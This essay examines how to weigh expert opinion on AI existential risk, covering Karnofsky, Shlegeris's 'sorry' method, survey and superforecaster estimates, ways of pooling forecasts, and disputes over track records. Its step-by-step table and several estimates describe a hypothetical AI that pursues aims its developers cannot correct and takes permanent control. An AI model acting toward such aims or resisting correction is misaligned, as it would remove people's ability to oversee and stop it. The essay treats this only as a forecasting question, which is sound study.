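Karnofsky's slowest change of mind was about AI. He first heard Yudkowsky's concerns in 2007 and felt unqualified to judge them, so he looked for endorsements from people with relevant expertise and found hardly any. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explains that he guessed the experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned and weren't bothering to state them. He thought the main reason was that future AI might work as a tool that people consult, not as an agent that acts on its own goals.

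Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* describes in more detail how this guess proved wrong. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met people who worked in AI and learned that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in AI risk or afraid of seeming unserious. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, but it won a good deal of praise, and the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem. Karnofsky saw no researcher use the argument about tools, and friends told him that many of the book's points were new to people in the field.

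Karnofsky had deferred to a judgement that the experts had never made. Their silence was much weaker evidence than he thought, though that doesn't mean the worriers were right. His mistake shows a risk in following Lewis's advice to imagine what many reasonable people would think if they looked into a neglected question, because it is easy to attribute to those people objections that no real expert holds.

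Karnofsky returned to the problem in *AI Timelines* (2021). By then he gave about a 50% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, would arrive by 2060. This is an estimate of timing, not a p(doom), but it raises the same question of whether to act on it without an expert consensus.

He describes a sceptic who finds the claim that we live in the most important century too wild. It sounds like self-delusion to her, and she doesn't trust herself to assess the arguments. She thinks the people discussing them are few and alike, and seem to be telling themselves a story about their place in history, supported by charts. She wants to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised one another's work and reached a consensus like the one on climate change.

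Karnofsky has felt most of this himself, but he rejects the last step. The sceptic has no field of experts to consult, because the question draws on subjects as far apart as neuroscience and economic history. AI researchers know part of the answer, but he compares relying on them alone to relying on oil or solar companies to forecast climate change. He also doubts that an academic field would suit the question, which is more like predicting an election than studying political science.

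He then argues that there may not be time to wait. If greenhouse gas emissions had only just begun to rise and climate science did not exist, it would be a bad idea to spend decades building the field before cutting emissions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, makes a similar complaint about legislation in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). Congress can take several years to act, and he thinks that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in that time. Such urgency is a reason to act only for someone who already gives the hypothesis a reasonable chance.

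Karnofsky's second reply is that taking the hypothesis seriously is a good way to find its flaws. Open Philanthropy wrote technical reports on the main arguments and commissioned outside reviews of several. The reviewers disagreed with some points, but Karnofsky thinks the hypothesis survived. Any better critics who think the idea too silly to answer are more likely to speak up once it is influential.

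Finally, Karnofsky argues that a person who always waits for consensus will be late to any important problem that only a few people have noticed. He accepts some risk of self-delusion for the sake of "doing the right thing when it counts most". He is right about the danger of waiting, but someone who never waits will act on many false alarms. He asks people to investigate as far as is practical first, which removes some of them. He doesn't estimate how many of the remaining warnings are true, so his argument supports acting on a worry more than becoming more confident in it.

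Karnofsky's original reason for doubt was a scarcity of endorsements, which no longer exists. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners, signed a statement about the risks of Anthropic's AI development, though such signatures don't provide a probability.

Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he said humanity was handling the arrival of human-level AI about as badly as possible. He still gave a roughly 50% chance of things going well even if humanity stays reckless. Things can fail to go well without a permanent catastrophe, so the remaining probability is not his p(doom).

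### Saying "sorry"

Karnofsky's method helps a person choose, but it can leave her unsure why she believes what she does. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, addresses this problem in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (Shlegeris, 2020). He once accepted a very short argument for working on AI safety: superintelligent AI would be a big deal, nobody knows how to give it a good goal, so it may be worth trying to find out.

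He later noticed how much this left out. AI might become powerful gradually, so that people encounter systems as capable as dozens of humans before one as capable as humanity. Some other upheaval might come first. It might also be impossible to do useful work until people know what the technology will look like. Shlegeris thinks there are good answers to all three objections and doesn't regret having been convinced, but he does regret not noticing that his argument was only a sketch, because someone who mistakes a sketch for a proof may not recognise an objection that should change their mind.

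Shlegeris borrows his remedy from Lean, a computer program that checks mathematical proofs. A mathematician who hasn't yet proved a step can type "sorry" in its place, and Lean will accept the step for now and check the rest. She might start with a single "sorry" for the whole theorem, split it into three smaller ones, and replace them with real proofs one at a time. Shlegeris suggests treating the case for AI safety work this way. You can write "I believe this because Nick Bostrom says so" and keep believing it, but you now know what kind of outside information could change your mind.

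Open Philanthropy divided its own case similarly. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls an early summary of the hypotheses his research team investigated there: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad."

Suppose the reader now writes out the argument behind her 60%. She gives each of the first three steps a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Step | Her figure | What it rests on | What would change it |
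|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Within 30 years, AI can outdo people at most work, including research | 90% | Sorry: forecasts and developers' statements | Progress stalls for several years |
| 2. Some such system pursues aims that its developers did not intend and cannot correct | 80% | Her own study of the arguments | A flaw in the arguments, or a reliable way to detect and correct such aims |
| 3. It takes permanent control before people can stop it | 85% | Sorry: one writer's account of a sudden leap in ability | Evidence that abilities grow gradually and people catch failures early |
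| 4. Work she could do now would lower the risk | None | Sorry: career advice | Researchers in the field cannot explain how their projects would help |

The first three steps multiply to about 61%. She had thought of this as her own impression, but she has examined only the second step. If she finds that well-informed people are divided on the third and lowers it to 30%, her p(doom) falls to about 22%, even though her estimate for the second step hasn't changed. If the same writer persuaded her of both the first and third steps, she should lower both if she loses faith in him. Halving their original figures would bring 61% down to about 15%.

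Writing out the steps also shows her where to look next. In an interview recorded in October 2025, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, Cotra, who has long studied AI forecasts, observes that people's views on AI risk track how much they expect AI to speed up science and technology. Experts' estimates of AI's impact differ by a factor of 1,000. Faster change would leave people less time to notice and repair a failure, so the reader might learn more by investigating her third step than by collecting more people's overall estimates.

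The fourth step doesn't affect p(doom), but a career may depend on it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky believes that safety research, once frustrating and mostly theoretical, now offers many concrete projects, and he lists 39. Shlegeris once asked a researcher how their project would make powerful AI easier to align if it went as well as it possibly could, and the researcher hadn't really thought about it. The reader can test Karnofsky's claim by asking other researchers the same question.

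A Lean proof with even one "sorry" in it proves nothing, but people have to act on arguments that contain several. Shlegeris thinks real questions usually call for weighing many arguments, as in cluster thinking, and he often changes his mind about a single argument while his larger views shift slowly. The table is therefore best used as one of the reader's perspectives on AI risk. It covers only one route to catastrophe, and the 61% figure is no more robust than the weakest assumption behind it.

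Some commenters thought that asking for a complete argument could harm research. Jeff Kaufman pointed out that academics often make progress by playing with ideas they don't yet understand. Max Daniel gave the example of squaring the circle with ruler and compass, a problem that mathematicians settled after about 2,000 years, using tools developed for other purposes. Shlegeris replied that researchers need a story that persuades them, even if it persuades no one else, and that in his experience those who have one do better work on AI safety. He offered no systematic evidence for this, and said he would love to see a good study of historical cases.

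### Deferring inside a community

Shlegeris thinks newcomers to effective altruism are often right to defer to people who have spent years on a question. But if they only defer, they never practise the thinking that gave those people good opinions, and may not learn the arguments. He recalls that his student group at Stanford was sceptical of effective altruist organisations in 2015, and he had the impression that student members five years later were less so. He also worries that members who are embarrassed to ask questions will not examine weak shared beliefs, and that careful newcomers will notice and leave.

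Shlegeris is just as wary of a community that looks down on deference. He thinks somebody who runs an organisation's finances shouldn't have to feel inadequate for not having worked out her own view of AI. He would like people to be free to act on arguments they haven't checked, and to say that a step makes no sense to them without seeming to rebel against the conclusion. He has acted on unchecked arguments himself. *Epistemic deference*, a page of notes on Issa Rice's website, quotes him on how he chose which causes to prioritise: "I just made friends with people whose cause prioritization I trust".

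Richard Ngo replied that experienced effective altruists have better opinions except where the whole community is wrong. If AI risk is not a big deal, members' opinions about it get worse the longer they stay in the community, and nobody inside will notice, because they all share the mistake. Shlegeris answered that he had been talking about averages and that members' opinions were obviously correlated, and asked whether the correlation mattered. Ngo thought it odd to discuss deference only to other effective altruists, as if they were the only people with good opinions.

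David Manheim explained that when insiders share errors, an outsider's view can help more than another insider's, even if the outsider is slightly less accurate. The average of the hundred judges with partly shared errors had a typical error of about 0.55, and adding more of them would barely lower it. Adding one independent outsider, with a typical error of 1.2 against each insider's 1, would lower it to about 0.50 if the outsider's view were weighted correctly.

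Another commenter, Linch, wondered whether the movement should accept the risk of being wrong together, as a start-up does. Investors can afford to back many companies that fail, as long as they don't all fail for the same reason. Ngo answered that a failed start-up runs out of money, while a mistaken altruistic movement can keep attracting donations and talented people.

Shlegeris's method doesn't by itself stop a reader from mistaking one source for several. She could mark three steps with "sorry", ask three effective altruists about them, and get three answers that all come from the same essay. To notice this, she would also have to write down beside each "sorry" whom she is trusting and where that person got the view.

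## Whom to defer to on AI risk, and how their forecasts have fared

Three groups could be considered experts on AI catastrophe. Machine-learning researchers know the technology, alignment researchers have studied this particular danger, and some general forecasters have a good record on other subjects. Their typical estimates of the risk differ by a factor of about ten, so a reader who decides to defer must still choose which group to defer to.

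### What each group estimates

The usual source for machine-learning researchers' forecasts is a survey from October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected predictions from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The newest figures for people who work on AI risk come from *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026.

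Superforecasters are people whose past predictions about world events have been unusually accurate. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews that tournament, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* adds answers that a panel of AI experts gave in mid-2026.

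| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", no deadline | 5% |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% |
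| Panel of AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

These people were estimating different things. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity might not be permanent, and AI could take permanent control without killing anyone. The summit's question doesn't mention AI, so its 25% includes nuclear war and engineered diseases.

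The figure for AI researchers is also getting old. AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results of a 2024 round as "coming soon" in October 2025, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still uses the 2023 answers as its benchmark. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That result doesn't update the figure, because a researcher could favour slowing or stopping with a p(doom) of 5% or of 50%.

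AI researchers may not hold their forecasts firmly. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when machines could do every occupation that well. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, though the two questions describe nearly the same achievement. Grace and colleagues also warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

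The summit has a different problem, which is who attended. The organisers acknowledge that most attendees had probably already concluded that existential risks deserve dedicated work. One commenter complained that the guest list favoured a single cluster of views, representing perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Selection of this kind can have a large effect on estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, answering a question adapted from the 2023 survey, gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event began, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers.

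Individual specialists often give higher figures than the summit's median, but their timeframes and conditions differ too much for an average to be meaningful. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gives more than 10% to extinction within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has now joined its board, gives no number, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes his expectation that people will permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it "without more robust alignment".

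Shlegeris's estimate of AI risk depends heavily on whether "risk" means takeover or extinction. In the comments beneath the summit survey, he puts the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks about a quarter of takeovers would lead to human extinction. Together, these figures would imply a roughly 9% chance of extinction from such a takeover.

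### Finding the middle

Suppose the reader consults three equally reliable people, who give estimates of 1%, 10% and 90%. She wants to follow Lewis and favour none of them. The median of their estimates is 10%, and the mean is about 34%. She could also turn the estimates into odds (1 to 99, 1 to 9, and 9 to 1), multiply these together, take the cube root and turn the result back into a probability. This is the geometric mean of the odds:

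(1/99 × 1/9 × 9)^(1/3) ≈ 0.216, and 0.216/1.216 ≈ 18%.

All three methods treat the three people alike, so strong modesty permits her to report 10%, 18% or 34%.

Lewis's oak tree example does not settle whether the mean of credences or the geometric mean of odds is the better method, because the same argument can support either, depending on the scoring rule. When we scored Adam and Beatrice by squared distance from the truth, the mean of their credences beat their average score whether or not the tree was an oak. Suppose we instead score each person by the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what turned out to be true, with higher scores being better. The geometric mean of their odds, which gives a credence of about 0.62, then beats their average score by about 0.09 whether or not the tree is an oak.

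The methods differ most in how they treat extreme opinions. If the lowest of the three estimates falls from 1% to one in a million, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric method's result drops from 18% to 1%. A single estimate of exactly zero would make the geometric result zero, regardless of the others. A commenter on the summit survey notes that seven people in the 2022 tournament gave exactly zero for extinction caused by AI.

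*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The mean of the two is about 10%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%.

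The mean makes sense if the reader thinks one camp is roughly right but can't tell which. If she gives 20% and 0.12% equal chances of being the right answer, the mean is about 10%. The geometric method makes more sense if she thinks both camps are misjudging the same evidence, one too high and the other too low by a similar factor. The dispute over AI seems closer to the first case, because the two sides disagree about how the world works and not just about how to read a shared measurement, but the reader has to judge that for herself too.

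Consulting more sources won't necessarily help. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the 2023 survey question. Those models learned from much of the same writing about AI, quite possibly including the survey, so their answers are far from 241 independent judgments.

### What the track records show

A reader could try to choose between the groups by checking which has predicted better. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared those outcomes with the forecasts.

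Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The domain experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that models reached on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, three standard tests of language models. The superforecasters had assigned 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts had thought 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%.

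On each of these four questions, the experts gave the real outcome between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The four results have much the same cause, which is that AI improved faster than most people expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Treating them as independent would mean multiplying the ratios to get about 65, and somebody who had trusted both groups equally on AI progress would then be almost certain that the experts were the better guide. A ratio of about three to one is easier to defend. At that ratio, readers have reason to lean towards the experts on the speed of AI progress without ignoring the superforecasters.

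The two groups were about equally accurate over the 38 questions. Experts did worse on some of the climate questions. For example, they expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Individual members of both groups also failed to beat two simple methods, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend.

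The tournament does support Lewis on one point: pooling opinions worked, even though most participants had misjudged AI. The median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average performer and someone in the top sixth.

The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants in its forecasting tournament by their accuracy on the short-run questions and found almost no correlation between accuracy and estimates of long-run risk. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest, so the tournament didn't show whose p(doom) to believe.

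This is less surprising if we split p(doom) into the chance that very powerful AI arrives and the chance of catastrophe if it does. Test scores are mostly evidence about the first. Suppose a superforecaster gives a 40% chance to very powerful AI by 2100 and a 5% chance to catastrophe if it arrives, for a total of 2%. If the Olympiad result convinces him that very powerful AI is certain to arrive, his total rises only to 5%. Similarly, the 2026 expert panel's median estimate was five times higher for rapid progress than for slow progress, but was still only 10%.

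Superforecasters do take AI risk seriously. In the 2026 survey, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, and the experts' was 62%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some participants expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity. Tests of mathematical skill can't show whether those participants are right.

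People with views common in AI safety have also done well at forecasting near-term AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a group it loosely describes as junior AI professionals who expect AI to outdo humans at every task by 2040 and think the consequences might be horrible. Their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. This counts in their favour on timing, but as evidence about catastrophe it has the same limits. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, which may be too late to help somebody choosing a career now.

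### Does Yudkowsky deserve extra weight?

The reader could defer to the person who has thought about the problem longest, rather than to a group. Many effective altruists seemed to be doing this with Yudkowsky in 2022, when he published an essay suggesting that humanity was almost certain to die soon. The essay contained little new argument but provoked a strong reaction, which the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel took as a sign of how much people were deferring to Yudkowsky's beliefs.

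Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky had probably spent more time on AI risk than anyone and had developed many of the original arguments, both obvious reasons to give his estimates a lot of weight. But Garfinkel also pointed to a series of dramatic predictions by Yudkowsky that had failed or looked overconfident in hindsight. In his late teens and early twenties, for instance, Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to kill everyone, probably within a decade. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk deserved no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers.

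He later conceded several faults in this argument. He had picked the first examples that came to mind, after reading old material that had already given him a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record. He had called the examples cherry-picked, but hadn't explained how he found them or shown how to weigh them against Yudkowsky's expertise. He was also no longer sure about the example on Yudkowsky's use of theorems about rational choice. But he stood by the nanotechnology example. He said that although plenty of people write foolish things when they are young, few start an organisation because they believe a new technology is about to kill everyone.

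Another AI researcher objected that Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. The researcher argued that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided big claims. On this view, Yudkowsky may well be overconfident, but deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and by that standard he has done better than almost anyone. The effective altruist community had moved a long way towards his position over the previous decade.

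Garfinkel replied that innovative thinkers can have untrustworthy credences. The first person to take a neglected theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, and may have taken it seriously early because they were too confident. By 2022 most effective altruists already took AI risk seriously, and they needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%.

Garfinkel's argument is the stronger one for the reader, who already takes the idea seriously and only has to put a number on it. But his critic also pointed out that people who state their own impressions, as Lewis asked them to, will make more conspicuous mistakes than people who have already moved towards the consensus. That should affect how she judges anyone's record. If she trusts only people with spotless records, she may end up relying on people who were deferring to others.

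### Did Open Philanthropy's estimates mislead people?

In December 2025 Yudkowsky criticized his critics' own track record, arguing that Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism had spent years promoting badly wrong estimates and had used them to direct funding. His main examples were a 2020 model by Ajeya Cotra, which gave 2050 as the median date for transformative AI, and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. Yudkowsky thought Carlsmith had reached such a low figure only by splitting the catastrophe into many stages and multiplying their probabilities.

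Yudkowsky compared himself to a passenger shouting for everyone to get into the lifeboats. A man in a much more expensive suit then announces that, by his expert analysis, there is a 10% chance of the ship taking on enough water to sink as early as next week. Yudkowsky asked for evidence that people who expected AI in less than 30 years, or put the chance of ruin above 10%, had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. He said it would not be enough to show that the organisation had let them voice their disagreement.

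Some of the replies contradicted his account. One person wrote that many staff had held such views, and that most of the money for AI safety had probably gone to projects aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk, partly because staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios. Another recalled finding Carlsmith's report silly at the time, and believed that most people making grants on AI risk had higher estimates. Others cited Karnofsky, who wrote in late 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. None of these replies included an audit of the grants, and recollections are only weak evidence of power over money, which is what Yudkowsky had asked for.

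If the replies are right, though, outsiders who deferred to the published figures may have been deferring to numbers that many insiders didn't believe. They could read Cotra's 2050 and Carlsmith's 5%, but not the private opinions of the people making the grants. One participant remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by people close to Open Philanthropy who wanted to take short timelines seriously. The speakers asked for secrecy because they feared that speaking openly would attract others to AI without making them more careful.

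Cotra's date now looks late to the community that once relied on it. The median respondent at the 2026 summit gave a 50% chance that AI able to fully automate more than 90% of today's jobs would exist by 2033, though this is a somewhat different milestone from hers. But the alternatives at the time weren't obviously better. Cotra's model projected that someone would spend $1 billion on training a single AI system in 2025. According to one participant in the dispute, superforecasters in 2022 expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, and didn't expect one to cost $300 million until 2050. In 2017, Yudkowsky bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, which may turn out to be a larger error in the other direction.

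The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo seems to have got the most from Cotra's model. He went through her spreadsheet, replaced the assumptions he disagreed with and arrived at a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if the same model can produce 2030 or 2050, the answer must come from the user's intuitions. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions. Either way, he checked the steps behind Cotra's figure, much as Shlegeris recommends, and avoided an error he would have adopted by simply deferring to her.

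The dispute is much weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Nobody yet knows whether Carlsmith's 5% estimate was too low, and a mistake about when AI will arrive doesn't mean he was wrong about what it will do.

### Scott Alexander's estimate

Alexander, whose 2017 review defended the outside view, has since set out his own forecasts in *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 25% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045.

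On these dates he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its members disagree with one another, so he uses a mixture of his own judgement and caution to choose between them. He prefers Eli Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's earlier ones, partly because he agrees more with Lifland when they talk and can't entirely follow Kokotajlo's argument that a shortage of computing power won't slow progress. He also admits to "cowardly Outside View reasons" for the preference.

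His estimates of catastrophe assume that AI has become powerful enough that humans could no longer stop it if it wanted to eliminate them. Given the effort companies now put into safety, he thinks there is a 20% chance that the first such AIs will want to eliminate humanity. He would say 50% if companies made only the effort that ordinary commercial incentives encourage. If those AIs don't eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails humanity's potential, such as an AI loyal to an abhorrent regime.

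Alexander's estimates imply about a 44% chance of extinction or a comparable permanent loss, assuming that AI passes the point of no return. The total adds 24% (30% of the remaining 80%) to the 20% that might be quoted alone as his p(doom). It is well above the summit's median of 25%, even though he describes himself as more optimistic about alignment than the average person who thinks about AI safety. His definition of a permanent loss is broad and he sets no deadline, which may explain much of the difference.

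Alexander suspects that he is optimistic about alignment because he doesn't understand the techniques well enough to see their flaws. Although this is a reason to defer, he says he can't use the outside view here, because he gives the optimistic and pessimistic sides about equal weight as evidence. Most of the specialists who know alignment in detail are pessimistic, while most other AI experts, ordinary people and common sense are on the optimistic side. He therefore keeps an opinion that he calls ignorant.

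Giving specialists and everybody else equal weight doesn't by itself justify keeping your original estimate. Suppose the specialists' typical estimate is 60% and everybody else's is 5%. The mean is 32.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 22%. Alexander's 20% for hostile AI is close to the 22%, so he would barely need to change it if he pooled opinions that way, but he would have to raise it if he used the mean. Lewis would tell him to adopt the pooled figure with little confidence, whatever his starting estimate. The reader, whose own impression is 60%, would have to lower her estimate a lot under either method, and Alexander's reason for keeping his wouldn't justify keeping hers.
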